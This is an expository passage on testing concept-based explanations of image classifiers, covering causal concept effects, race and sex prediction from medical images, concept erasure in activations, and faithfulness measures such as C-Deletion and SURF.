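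The same approach works for many other properties. An experimenter can filter out a band of frequencies, give all films the same average brightness, lower the resolution, or paint out a structure such as the heart. Wagner and colleagues similarly swapped colour channels and found that their model needed yellow to recognise school buses. Some properties can be changed in only one direction. An experimenter can easily blur a sharp film but cannot recover the finest detail lost in a portable film, which sharpening software can only estimate.

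### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the result of such a test a formal definition. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier with output f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E is an average over images I, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that lack it.

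Suppose half of the hospital's films come from the portable machine and are slightly blurred. The average probability of pneumonia is 70% on these films and 40% on the sharp ones. This 30-point difference is a poor measure of the effect of blur, because patients who need a bedside film are sicker. Now suppose the hospital could produce both versions of every film. The average for the portable films falls from 70% to 65% when they are sharp, and the average for the others rises from 40% to 45% when they are blurred. The average over all films is then (70 + 45)/2 = 57.5% with blur and (65 + 40)/2 = 52.5% without it, so the causal concept effect is 5 points. The remaining 25 points come from other differences between the two groups of patients.

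Goyal and colleagues demonstrate the gap with images of a single bar. The classifier tells horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour, red or green. They drew the bars themselves, so they could recolour each one and measure exactly how colour affects the classifier. The table compares this exact effect with the plain difference between red and green images and with an estimate from generated pairs of images.

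| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Exact effect | Plain difference | Generated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the classifier does not use colour, but its output still differs between red and green images because more of the horizontal bars are red.

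Removing a concept from a photograph is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and a label for the concept. Changing only the label should add or remove the concept and leave the rest of the image the same. They applied this to a classifier that sorted portraits into men and women, trained on a set where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman with glasses, the classifier's probability of "woman" was 0.88. When the generator removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. With a classifier trained on a more balanced set (60% and 40%), the probability for another portrait changed only from 0.94 to 0.92.

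When the generator removes the glasses, it might also make the face look more masculine, because glasses and gender were correlated in its training data. Some of the 0.48 would then come from that change instead of the glasses. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that generators are vulnerable to this and suggest two checks, which they ran on coloured digits. A label assigned by coin toss should have no effect, and its measured effect was 0.003. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect, and the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Failing either check would suggest a serious error, but passing both doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

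The estimate also depends on which images are compared. The last column of the table is based on comparing two generated images. When Goyal and colleagues instead compared the original image with a generated one, the estimate in the last row fell from 0.59 to 0.30, about half the exact effect. A generated image can differ from the original in many small ways besides the concept, and these differences cancel out better when both images are generated.

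The causal concept effect is an average, so it can also hide effects that cancel out. If blur raises the predicted probability of pneumonia by 20 percentage points on half of the films and lowers it by 20 points on the rest, the average effect is zero even though the classifier depends heavily on blur. The hospital should also look at the difference for each film.

### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to identify a feature by removing properties from the image. The researchers trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task radiologists generally consider close to impossible. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital. Guessing would give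 an AUC of 0.5.

The researchers first checked whether known differences between the groups could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, diagnoses and body build gave 0.65. These properties are therefore not enough to predict race as well as the networks do, though the networks may still use them. When the researchers trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. The researchers don't explain this drop in the main text.

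They then altered the films in many ways. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, states which experiments trained new networks and which only tested the original one. The table gives the preprint's AUC for White patients, except in the brightness row, which gives the AUC for Black patients. The diameters are those of circles around the centre of the frequency spectrum, where the lowest frequencies lie.

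| Change to the chest films | New network trained? | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.94 |
| Only frequencies between diameters 10 and 150 kept | Yes | 0.91 |
| The same frequencies removed | Yes | 0.82 |
| Resolution lowered to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | 0.96 |
| Resolution lowered to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63 |
| Brightness capped at 60%, to hide bone density | Yes | 0.96 |
| One of nine squares blacked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
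| Only one of nine squares kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Noise added | No | 0.70 |
| Blur added | No | 0.62 |
| Only the lungs kept | No | 0.73 |
| Only the area outside the lungs kept | No | 0.87 |
| Area marked by Grad-CAM covered | No | 0.79 |

(The resolution tests used a different network, which reached 0.97 on films of the usual size.)

No single alteration removed the information about race without ruining the X-ray. A network that saw only one band of frequencies reached an AUC of 0.91, and a network that saw everything except that band still reached 0.82 (second and third rows). Much of the evidence must therefore be present more than once, as with the two hospital tags that were each enough for a diagnosis. When the researchers removed the low frequencies and left only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but new networks still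 predicted race well from them.

However, as with any retraining test, the rows with new networks show only what information was left in the altered films. The original network might still have relied almost entirely on bone density.

The last five rows are for the original network, tested on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Blur lowered the AUC to 0.62, perhaps because the network relied on fine detail or because it handled blurred films poorly. The figures are also uncertain. The text of both versions gives a range of 0.74 to 0.80 for noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blur, but the preprint's table has 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur, so somebody may have mixed up two rows.

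The Grad-CAM maps did not help to find the feature. Five radiologists examined maps of randomly chosen images and found no consistent anatomical pattern, and Gichoya and colleagues call the saliency maps "non-contributory". The maps could still be faithful. If nearly every part of a film carries evidence of race, faithful maps could mark the shoulder on one film and the abdomen on the next, and they would puzzle the radiologists as much as wrong maps would.

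Covering the marked area does not settle this either. Banerjee and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle containing all the strongly marked pixels and hid everything inside it. In the preprint, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and White patients, and from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients. The published article reports only that the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher. The preprint describes no control with a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the film, so hiding any large piece of the image might have caused the same drop.

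An important question for the hospital is whether its pneumonia classifier uses race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect diseases, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. It predicted race with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86, so the disease network contained information about race, but this doesn't show that its diagnoses depended on that information. Testing that would require changing whatever reveals race on a film and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody knows how to remove race from a film, even though the property is easy to name.

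### Equipment and settings

The networks may have recognised how staff had taken the film rather than anything about the body. Gichoya and colleagues thought this explanation insufficient, because their networks worked at other hospitals and the prediction held up when they trained networks on films from a single type of equipment or a single location. But staff can use different exposures and angles on the same machine, so training on films from one machine doesn't hold those settings constant.

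Later work gives the acquisition settings a larger role. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for such factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in some patient groups. If the correction works, it is useful even if nobody identifies everything the networks respond to.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, went further and discarded the anatomy. They reduced each film to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, and race was still predictable. Shuffling all the pixels of a film wouldn't change these counts, so the feature has no location and no pixel map could display it. It may reflect the exposure or the proportions of bone, fat and air in the body, but we can't tell which from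 the counts alone.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, through known differences between the patient groups. This makes it more plausible that something similar happens with chest films, though the two kinds of image have little in common. Equipment settings probably explain part of the chest film result, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for an AUC as high as 0.98.

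### Sex in retinal photographs

Ophthalmologists were similarly surprised, since they do not normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model that can in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, they used 175,825 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. Accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 78.6% on photographs from another source. The fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, stood out as important for the predictions.

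Other researchers started with properties of the retina rather than a location in the image. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted sex from measurements such as the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the paths of the blood vessels. In young adults, the predictions had an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas had more green and blue, a more oval disc, and a main artery that ran closer to the fovea.

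The gap between 0.779 and 0.93 suggests that the list of named properties is incomplete, but it doesn't measure what is missing, because the two results come from different people and different kinds of model.

A map can also mark the right place and still mislead. If a model used the distance between an artery and the fovea, a map might well mark the fovea, and an ophthalmologist would look for something unusual inside it rather than its position relative to the artery. Painting out the fovea would probably change the prediction too, because it would remove one end point of the distance. Testing the distance itself requires a pair of images in which the artery has moved slightly and the fovea looks the same.

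### Regenerating the input without a concept

Some concepts are too complicated to filter or paint out. A model that looks for crimes in security footage might depend on an arrest, which involves several people, their movements and a result. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, test such models by regenerating the input with part of its content left out. The models they test don't read pixels but features, lists of numbers that another network has computed from the video, so they regenerate these features:

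1. A network turns the features of a video into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restrained person.
2. The researchers mask every chain of nodes that leads to an outcome.
3. They add noise to the original features, and a diffusion model removes the noise again, guided by the masked graph.
4. The detector scores the result, and the researchers compare its performance with that on features regenerated from the complete graph.

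Performance is measured as AUC on a scale from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, with six detectors, regenerating from the complete graph changed the AUC by at most 0.3 points. Leaving out the outcome chains lowered it by 4.2 to 6.8 points.

Such a drop could mean that the detectors react to any missing content. To check this, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev masked the same number of nodes at random in each video. This moved the features about as far from the complete version as leaving out the outcome chains did. But the AUC rose by 0.2 points on average with the random deletions, whereas it fell by 5.8 without the outcome chains. The difference was clear for all six detectors. The random deletions serve the same purpose as the matched squares in the test for small features, and are a better control than most deletion tests have.

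However, the result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the graph network. They trained it so that masking the outcome chains would change its summary of the graph. When they dropped this goal, removing the chains had no more effect than removing random nodes. When they also trained the diffusion model to make the masked versions different, removing random nodes harmed most detectors at least as much as removing the chains did.

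The training also used labels marking which videos are anomalous. In normal videos, the network learned to keep its summary nearly the same when the chains were missing. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks anomalous frames above normal ones, and all the anomalous frames come from anomalous videos, so a change that mostly affects those videos is likely to lower it. In the anomalous videos, random deletions moved the features almost as far as removing the chains did but hardly affected the AUC, which shows that the size of the change did not cause the drop. The direction of the change could still come partly from the labels.

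D'Amicantonio and Bondarev read the drop as dependence on the content that the graph describes, and warn against reading it as the effect of removing a concept. The network learned to build graphs from examples produced by a vision-language model, which describes videos in words, so the graph is not a neutral description. When the researchers tried three such models on the same videos, the models largely agreed on the nodes but hardly on the connections between them. Another model would have produced different outcome chains, and perhaps a different result.

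### The naming dilemma

Pixels can be deleted without naming the feature, because the map is used to choose which ones to remove. But deleting a pixel removes blur, brightness, scanner noise and anatomy together, so the test can't isolate any of them. Removing a named property from the whole image can isolate it, but only if someone has already thought of that property. If the hospital tests blur, brightness and tags, but the classifier relies on a compression artefact, all three tests may come out negative and the radiologists may conclude that the classifier is fine.

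Frequency filters and lower resolutions partly avoid the need to name the feature first, because an experimenter can try them all without a theory about it. But, as with a map over wavelets, someone would still have to work out which property in the frequency band matters. Gichoya and colleagues tried many such filters and could not isolate the features responsible.

A program can also suggest which properties to remove. *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how two sets of radiographs differ. The paper applies this method to films that a classifier confidently assigned to White or Asian patients, and concludes that recognition of race is largely driven by non-biological factors. This goes further than the evidence, because the classifier may ignore a difference that exists between the two sets. The descriptions are more useful as a list of candidates that someone can remove from the films,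 one at a time, to see whether the prediction changes.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) gets closer to a test because it uses a generator to show how films change as a classifier's prediction changes. Experts then try to explain the changes. In one case, a higher collarbone went with a lower predicted probability that the patient was Black. The experts suspected that the higher collarbone was a sign of bedside films from a portable machine, but then they would have expected a higher probability. Lower bone density didn't explain it either, so they could describe the change but not say what it stood for.

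A generator can also show only the changes it has learned to make. If it smooths away faint scanner noise, the noise will never appear as a candidate, so this approach is likely to be weakest for faint features.

### Using the result to judge a pixel map

A property test can support or contradict a map when the property has a location. In the heart-scan study *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Grad-CAM maps of a network that predicted race were brightest outside the heart, in areas such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and was lower when they cropped the images closely around it. Both results fit the maps but don't confirm them in detail, because a map that marked only the fat or only the artefacts would have fit the results equally well.

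If the property has no location, the test cannot show that a pixel map is wrong. Suppose the hospital finds that blur raises the classifier's predicted probability of pneumonia by 15 points. A map that marks the ribs may still be correct, because blur shows mainly at edges, such as those of the ribs. The test refutes only the radiologists' conclusion that the classifier used the ribs for medical reasons.

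The pair of films can make the map more informative, though. If the hospital uses the sharp version of a film as the baseline for the blurred one, integrated gradients shows where the blur changed the score. The map would probably still trace the ribs, but the radiologists would know that it showed the effect of the blur.

This comparison is valid only if the map and the test use the same model and the same film. An average over thousands of films is weak evidence about one patient's map, because the classifier may rely on blur only when the lungs look ambiguous. In the race study, the researchers tested most alterations on newly trained networks, so those tests could not show whether the original network's Grad-CAM maps were right.

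## Removing a concept inside the model

Goyal and colleagues needed a generator to remove the glasses from a portrait, and nobody knows how to remove race from a radiograph. If a concept has a vector in the model's activations, the hospital can try to remove it there. It runs a radiograph through the network up to a chosen layer, subtracts the concept from the activations, and runs the remaining layers on the result. This doesn't require an altered radiograph, and it doesn't matter how small or faint the concept looks in the original.

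### Subtracting a direction

Let h be the activations of a film at that layer and v a concept vector of length 1. The dot product h · v is the film's reading for the concept. Removal by projection subtracts that much of the vector:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

The new reading is zero. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the main difficulty. Let A = (1, 0) stand for the tag and B = (0.6, 0.8) for blur. A film with two units of tag and one unit of blur has the activation

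2A + B = (2.6, 0.8).

The reading for the tag is 2.6 instead of 2, because the blur contributes 0.6. Subtracting 2.6A leaves (0, 0.8), and the reading for blur is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One unit of blur on its own would give a reading of 1.0, so removing the tag has also removed 36% of the blur.

The lost share is the square of the overlap A · B. The overlap here is 0.6, so the loss is 36%. With an overlap of 0.1, it would be only 1%. If the "tag" vector leans towards blur, as in the earlier example of the portable machine, the test could mislead the hospital even on a film that has blur and no tag. Projecting out A lowers that film's blur reading from 1 to 0.64, so the pneumonia score may fall although there was no tag to remove.

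Whether it falls depends on the later layers. A layer with weights (0, 1.25) outputs 1 for one unit of blur and 0 for any amount of tag, before and after the projection, so the damage would not affect its output.

Subtracting 2A instead of 2.6A would remove the tag and leave the blur intact. To find the 2, the hospital has to work out the amounts of both concepts together. CRAFT does something similar when it sets one concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. The amounts are right only if the list of concepts includes every one that overlaps with the tag.

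### Linear erasure

After one projection, a classifier may still detect the concept from other directions. Researchers found this when trying to remove gender from text models' representations. INLP, published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing. LEACE, from 2023, needs only one calculation, which makes the average activation the same with and without the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

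Both methods can miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Suppose two activations (a, b) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the tag is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent, with each pair's two values equally likely. Both averages are (0, 0), so there is no difference to remove. Yet the next layer can compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which is 2 for every tagged film and 0 for the rest. If the pneumonia score doesn't change after linear erasure, the classifier may still be using the tag.

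### C-Deletion and C-Insertion

De Santis and colleagues use projection to test whether Visual-TCAV ranks concepts correctly. Their C-Deletion test measures how far the activations at each position in the layer point along the concept vector. It then removes only the excess over the average for random images, in ten equal steps, and records the class score after each step. This lowers the concept to its usual level instead of zero, which seems sensible. C-Insertion starts without the excess and adds it back.

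They tested 49 concept-class pairs, such as "striped" and "zebra", with 200 images per pair. They used the last layer of three networks trained on ImageNet and of one that classifies celebrity portraits by gender. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, averaged by the concept's rank in Visual-TCAV. A lower area means the score fell further.

| Network | Highest-ranked concept | Second | Third |
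| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 |
| ResNet50V2, portraits | 5.87 | 8.70 | – |

The order is right in every row. De Santis and colleagues point out that C-Insertion adds no independent evidence, since it follows the same path backwards. But the difference between the two areas equals the score that remains when the excess is fully removed. For the first ResNet50V2, this score is 10.0 for the highest-ranked concept, 17.9 for the second and 18.9 for the third, so the network depended on the first direction far more than on the other two.

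This is a weaker test of the concepts themselves. Two or three concepts per class are easy to rank, and the researchers did not remove a random direction of the same length as a control. More importantly, Visual-TCAV and C-Deletion use the same concept vector. If the vector for "striped" actually represented grassland, both methods would measure the importance of grassland and could still agree perfectly.

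### A two-step test for object detectors

In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) test concept maps of object detectors. They draw the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the credit for an output back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs according to how much they contributed. At a chosen layer, they keep only the credit that points along the concept vector, then continue back to the pixels. For a detected cat and the concept "eye", the map should mark the cat's eyes.

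They test such a map by removing pixels, the highest-ranked first, and measuring two things:

1. They track the detector's score for the object. If it falls, the marked pixels matter for the detection.
2. They track how much of the credit inside the network still points along the concept vector. If this share falls too, the pixels carried what the vector responds to.

For the concepts "eye" and "wheel", the maps' pixel order lowered the detector's score much more than a random order did. The share of credit along the concept vector also fell sharply in the early steps. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that the maps faithfully reflect both how the concept is encoded and how the detector uses it.

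The wrong map can still do well when maps are judged by the object's score, though. The researchers compared several ways of computing the vector, and PatCAV did particularly well. They suspect this is because PatCAV also encodes the concept's surroundings. A map for "wheel" that marks the whole car would harm car detection more than a map that marks only the wheels. Tracking the credit doesn't solve this, because the same vector is used both to choose the pixels and to evaluate the result.

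The vectors used in C-Deletion may also include a concept's surroundings, because De Santis and colleagues compute them in the same way as a simplified version of PatCAV. Motzkus and colleagues also found that a vector for "wheel" responded best to wheels of a certain size and orientation on a certain type of vehicle. They doubt that such vectors capture the full meaning of a concept.

### The case against deletion

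Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness for methods such as CRAFT that discover their own concepts. They give two reasons:

- **It is unclear how to delete a concept.** Setting it to zero should remove all of it and nothing else, but common replacement values don't guarantee this.
- **The altered activations may be unrealistic.** A highly nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on them. Someone could even train a model to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature by behaving differently on unrealistic inputs.

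The overlap between tag and blur illustrates the first problem, and the second is the familiar out-of-distribution problem inside the network. Kumar and Ahuja took both objections from research on pixels and ran no deletion tests themselves.

Their alternative, SURF, leaves the activations unchanged and checks whether a person could work out the model's output from the explanation. For each class, it multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by the concept's importance, then adds the results. Suppose a film has 2 units of "tag" with importance 0.5 and 1 unit of "haze" with importance 3. The reconstructed score for pneumonia is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the model's score is 4.2, the error is 0.2.

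SURF averages these errors over all classes. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities p and p̂ and computes

½ Σ |p − p̂|,

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's last layer, and on two randomised ones. The error in the probabilities was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 with random concept vectors as well. An earlier measure ignored the importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. Another measure reproduced the network's top class for 9% of images when given the perfect explanation and, in one version, for 98% when given the completely random one.

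They then tested seven methods with five concepts per class on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes.

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

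Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In another task, the sparse autoencoder reproduced a network's estimates of people's ages with an average error of 3.67 years, which is large given that the network's own error was 5.14 years. CDISCO's error was 32.6 years.

However, the table partly measures whether a method's importances have the right scale. CRAFT's importances are shares of the variation in the output, and ICE's are TCAV scores, which are fractions of images. Neither was meant as a multiplier for a class score, so the reconstructed score can be far off even if the method has found the right concepts. Kumar and Ahuja computed MCD's importances from the network's own weights, which do have the right scale. They could reply that an importance is of little use if nobody can use it to reconstruct the output. That is reasonable, but stricter than CRAFT's claim,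 and Shanklin and colleagues' point about specifying the claim applies here too.

An explanation can also score well on SURF without being informative. The perfect explanation by this measure has a single "concept" per class, such as "whatever counts as evidence for pneumonia". Kumar and Ahuja accept that users should combine SURF with a check of whether people can understand the concepts. SURF works only for the last layer of a network.

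### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Kumar and Ahuja's version learned 505 directions and used five at a time. The hospital could test a direction by setting its coefficient to zero and running the rest of the classifier. It should compare the resulting output with the output from the full reconstruction, because reconstructing the activations also changes the output slightly.

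Sparse autoencoders usually learn by minimizing reconstruction error, which Kumar and Ahuja note has no clear relation to prediction error, so they could miss a hidden shortcut. Suppose a scanner pattern moves the activations by 0.1 and the last layer multiplies this by 50, which adds 5 to the score. A visible rib moves them by 3 with a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.3. Leaving out the scanner pattern adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error, while leaving out the rib adds 9. The autoencoder would therefore learn the rib first and might never learn the pattern. De Santis and colleagues also warn that these methods often fail to extract concepts that matter for the task.

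### In defence of deletion

In the last layer, which is the only one that SURF covers, the objection about unpredictable behaviour has little force. The class score there is a weighted sum, w · h plus a constant, so projecting out v lowers it by exactly

(h · v)(w · v).

Removing a concept's direction changes the classifier's score by the amount of that direction in the film multiplied by the weight the classifier gives it. The score is a weighted sum, so it is computed the same way however unusual the altered activations are. Overlapping concepts remain a problem.

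Deletion can also reveal an error that SURF misses. Suppose one activation records the tag and another records blur, and the two are equal on every film because all tagged films are blurred to the same degree. The classifier's score is twice the tag activation. An explanation that assigns blur an importance of 2 reproduces the score exactly on every film, so its SURF error is zero. Setting the blur activation to zero leaves the score unchanged, which shows that the explanation is wrong. The altered activations are out of distribution, since no film has the tag without blur, but only such activations can distinguish this explanation from the correct one, which assigns the importance to the tag.

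In earlier layers, unusual activations could do serious damage, so the test needs a control. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) used an informative one in *What is Missing?*, though they altered images instead of activations. For each of many units in a network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activate the unit least. The damage from pasting in any patch therefore accounted for about 15% of the fall from 2.98 to 0.94. The same calculation gives 40% for a vision transformer, so the hospital can't assume that the damage is small.

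The matching control for removal inside the model would be to subtract a random direction of the same length. If removing the "tag" direction lowers the pneumonia score much more than removing random directions does, unusual activations probably don't explain the drop.

### A direction, its name and its place

As the first section explained, a concept map can be trusted only if the model uses the direction, the direction represents the named concept, and the concept lies in the marked pixels. Removing the direction inside the model gives evidence only about the first condition, because the calculation uses the direction, the activations and the later layers, but not the concept's name or the map.

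Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, show how easily the name given to a concept direction can be wrong. They changed the pixels of example images by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, so that the network's activations moved towards the average for "honeycombed". With these examples, TCAV gave the concept "corgi" a higher score for the class "honeycomb" in every layer they tested. They also made stripes look unimportant for zebras. Examples altered for one network made stripes look unimportant in two others as well, one of them a vision transformer.

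The confidence intervals, based on 70 sets of random images, did not reveal the attack, because only the images without the concept vary between sets. If an engineer removed the altered "corgi" direction, the honeycomb score would probably fall, and the removal test would seem to confirm that corgis matter.

The same thing can happen at the hospital without an attacker if the tagged films all come from one machine. Brown and Kvinge found that even random noise in the examples shifted the scores.

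To check whether a vector is labelled correctly when people can't see the concept, the hospital needs pairs of films that differ only in that concept. It could measure the scanner's fixed pattern by averaging many blank exposures, then add that pattern to films from another machine. If the label "scanner" is right, the reading along the vector should rise when the pattern is added, and hardly change when the hospital adds a tag or alters the brightness instead.

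The same pairs, with and without the pattern, can show how much of the pattern's effect goes through the vector. Suppose adding the pattern raises the pneumonia score by 1.5, but only by 0.3 after the hospital projects out the vector. The vector then accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5, or 80% of the effect. The effect of adding a tag should stay about the same. If it doesn't, the projection has damaged another concept. If nobody has identified the pattern, the hospital can't make such pairs and can only describe the vector by how it was found, for instance as whatever separates one ward's films from the rest.

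Testing whether the concept lies in the marked pixels requires changing those pixels. Motzkus and colleagues measure the share of a map's positive credit that falls inside an outline of the concept, but people have to draw the outline, and they can't outline something they can't see. If the hospital has a pair of films, one with the concept and one without, it can replace the marked pixels in the first with those from the second. If the concept lies there, its reading should fall much more than when the hospital replaces an equally large area elsewhere. The concept's reading is more useful than the pneumonia score, which could fall for other reasons. If the reading falls by about the same amount wherever the hospital replaces pixels, the concept has no particular location and the map shouldn't mark one.

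The hospital should also check the map on films without the concept. De Santis and colleagues did this with lettered tags whose positions they knew. When they scaled all maps by the same limits, the average brightness on images without the tag was 0.003 for one tag and 0.001 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they stretched each map to its own minimum and maximum, the averages were 0.44 and 0.27. A radiologist looking at a stretched map could easily believe the network had found a tag where there was none.

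### Concepts that count when they are missing

A network can also raise a score because a concept is absent. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with one green pixel from images without any. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue pixels and a negative weight for green ones. On an image without green, integrated gradients marked the red and blue pixels, since there was no green pixel to mark. A removal test would support this map, because deleting the red and blue pixels lowers the score, but the map would still not show that the absence of green is what separates the two classes.

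Removing the concept inside the model can miss an effect in the same way. Suppose the score for "no pneumonia" is 3 on a film without a tag and 1 on a film with one. Projecting out the tag leaves the untagged film's score at 3, because there is nothing to remove, and raises the tagged film's score from 1 to 3. The hospital would find the effect only if it tested films from both classes, recorded the scores for both classes, and counted rises as well as falls.

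De Santis and colleagues trained a network on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras that carried the tags "C", "T" and "Z". When every training image had its tag, the network learned to classify anything with neither a "C" nor a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" almost no credit. But it keeps only positive credit, so it couldn't show that the network predicted zebra because the "C" and "T" were missing.

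Hesse and colleagues solve this by explaining a class on images from other classes. On an image with a green pixel, the map for "no green pixel" gives that pixel negative credit. The equivalent inside the model is to add the concept vector to the activations of films that lack the concept, in about the amount found in films that have it. C-Insertion doesn't do this, because it only restores what C-Deletion removed from the same image. If adding the "tag" direction to untagged films lowers the score for "no pneumonia", the classifier was using the tag's absence.

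A shortcut can remain after an attempt to remove it if the correction overlooks how the network uses a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. The table shows how many malignant lesions the networks recognised with and without a patch. The usual correction penalises credit that the patch receives for "benign". The extended correction also penalises the patch's credit for "malignant", whether positive or negative.

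| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 99% | 0% |
| Usual correction | 88% | 17% |
| Extended correction | 88% | 43% |

After the extended correction, the network still used the patch, since adding one halved the share of malignant lesions it recognised (last column). Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the correction removed the bias, because on images without patches the network's overall accuracy was 81%, the same as that of a network trained on unbiased data.
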